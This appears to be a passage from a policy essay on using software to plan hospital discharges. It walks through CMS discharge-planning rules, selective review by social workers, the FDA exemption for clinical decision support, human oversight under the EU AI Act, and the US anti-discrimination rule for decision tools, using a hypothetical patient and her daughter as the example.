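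CMS tells inspectors to verify that qualified staff have developed, supervised "and/or reviewed" the plan. The word "reviewed" is a weakness, because a hospital might conclude that software can write Ruth's plan and a nurse can approve it in thirty seconds. The nurse might spot a missing medicine, but she would be reading the same misleading record the software used, so she would approve the discharge home. CMS does allow inexperienced staff to draft plans if qualified colleagues check their work, but this is a weak precedent for software because a trainee has normally met the patient.

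Other parts of the same conditions make a paper-only review hard to defend. The hospital must include caregivers in the planning and discuss the results of the evaluation with the patient or a representative. It must also reassess the plan when the patient's condition changes or, according to CMS, when the available support changes significantly. Somebody therefore has to talk to Anna, which is the most important part of the job. A nurse can do this, but reading the file is no substitute, even when a social worker does it. If the nurse finds a family conflict, signs of pressure or a bill that nobody can pay, she should bring in a social worker.

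The conditions also apply once Anna admits that she can't cope. If the patient and family can't meet all the care needs, CMS expects the hospital to find out whether community services could let the patient go on living at home. A tool that recommends a nursing facility simply because there is no caregiver skips this step.

CMS revised this guidance in September 2025, but the rule on who may supervise a plan is the same as in 2020. The main recent addition, in force since July 2025, requires written procedures for transferring patients and yearly staff training. ICD10monitor's *New Requirements in Conditions of Participation* explains that the transfer procedures cover moves from the emergency department to a ward, between wards and between hospitals. More changes are possible, as Fierce Healthcare's *CMS proposes 2.4% bump to inpatient pay in fiscal 2026* reports that the agency asked for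 ideas on cutting regulation and named the conditions for hospitals and other providers as a potential target.

### Reviewing selected cases only

Hospitals already choose which patients get a full evaluation. CMS requires them to screen patients early and to document their screening criteria and the supporting evidence. Inspectors won't cite a hospital over timing if it identified the patient's need at least 48 hours before discharge and there is no evidence that late planning delayed the discharge or led to the wrong placement. Software could quickly screen every patient. A social worker could then spend an afternoon on one patient who needs help instead of ten minutes on each of 20 people, most of whom need nothing.

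Whether the hospital catches a case like Ruth's depends on how it selects cases. Selecting by the model's uncertainty, as SURGE-Ahead plans, would miss her because the caregiver entry makes the model more confident. Selecting by readmission risk might catch her now, since she has come back within three months, but would have missed her if Anna had reached her limit during the first stay. Asking what happens if a relative doesn't come would catch her both times, provided that someone asks again at each admission rather than copying the old answer.

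Staff will sometimes answer that question wrongly, so the hospital should also check some of the patients it did not select. US hospitals must already review a representative sample of discharge plans regularly, including those of patients readmitted within 30 days. That review comes too late to help the patients in the sample, but it can show which question was missing from the screening.

Selective review on this basis seems the best of the four positions, because social workers would review the cases where a plan could fail and nurses would handle the simpler ones. This proposal rests on reasoning, and nobody appears to have tested it. It would divide the acts roughly as follows.

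| Act | What software could do alone | What people must do first |
|---|---|---|
| Notifying a social worker | Send the notification | Nothing |
| Sending a referral | Ask about places without naming the patient, and prepare the form | Get the patient's consent |
| Setting a discharge date | Propose a date | Confirm that the patient is medically ready and has help for the first night |
| Choosing a destination | Suggest one and list what is unknown | Talk to the patient and caregiver, with a social worker if the plan rests on one relative or payment |

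### Device rules and the EU's AI Act

In the United States, software that makes the decision itself may also lose an exemption from medical device regulation. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some software as medical devices, but a 2016 law exempts certain decision support tools. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the FDA's final guidance from January, explains how the agency interprets the exemption.

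Two of the four criteria, which the law firm Hooper Lundy quotes from the statute, matter most here. The software must support or give recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. It must also enable the professional to "independently review the basis" for those recommendations, so that the professional does not rely mainly on the software.

A tool that books a nursing facility without anyone reading its advice would probably not meet either criterion. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) reports that FDA considers how automated the software is and how urgent the decision is when judging whether independent review is possible.

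The January guidance relaxes FDA's approach to tools that only advise. The 2022 version treated software that gave a single, specific answer as a device. FDA now says it won't enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other criteria are met. Gonzalez and Newberger note that the agency could withdraw this policy. The policy would help few discharge tools, since patients like Ruth usually have at least two reasonable destinations.

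It is also unclear how many discharge tools count as devices. FDA's *Step 2*, part of an online guide for developers, explains that software for the administrative support of a health care facility is generally not a device. A forecast of how many beds will be free next week is probably administrative support, while advice that Ruth needs inpatient rehabilitation is closer to a treatment recommendation.

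The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets stricter duties for high-risk systems. These include AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment, and AI that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential public services, including health care. A discharge tool could fall into either group, depending on its purpose and who uses it. The people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to disregard or reverse its output, and must be aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. The Act doesn't require them to be social workers. Many of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them.

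### What anti-discrimination law covers

US hospitals that receive federal health funding must also follow a rule on discrimination through decision support (45 CFR 92.210). The text, in eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), covers "any automated or non-automated" tool that supports clinical decisions, so a paper score like D2S2 counts as much as a language model. The rule has three parts:

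- A hospital must not use a tool to discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability.
- It must make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure any of these.
- For each tool it identifies, it must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination.

The second and third duties have applied since May 2025. They affect most discharge tools, because nearly all use age and many use measures of disability. A US hospital could still use SURGE-Ahead's simplified score, for instance, but it would have to consider whether the extra point for being 88 or over puts older patients at a disadvantage.

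The rule on decision support remains in force. In October 2025 a court struck down parts of the wider regulation that extended sex discrimination to gender identity, but the Federal Register (2026) notice of the decision does not list the rule among the affected provisions.

The other change, which may matter more, is that the US health department, HHS, ended disparate-impact liability under its Title VI rules in July 2026. Those rules ban discrimination by race, colour and national origin in programmes HHS funds. A practice has a disparate impact if it harms one group more than another, whether or not anyone intended it. The Chicago model that used postal codes is an example, since its developers never meant to favour white patients. HHS will now treat a disparate impact only as possible evidence of intentional discrimination.

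HHS did not announce a change to the decision-support rule itself. But the rule relies on Title VI's enforcement mechanisms for race, so hospitals and patients may well dispute whether it still covers unintended racial effects. A hospital could also argue that it never had to identify the Chicago model as a risk, because a postal code doesn't directly measure race.

Income, debt, housing and family support are not protected traits. A tool that offers Ruth less rehabilitation because she is behind on her rent probably doesn't break this rule, unless the debt is a proxy for her age, disability or another protected trait. The rule also doesn't protect Anna from a plan that assumes she will cope. A hospital that wants to prevent either outcome will have to test for it voluntarily.
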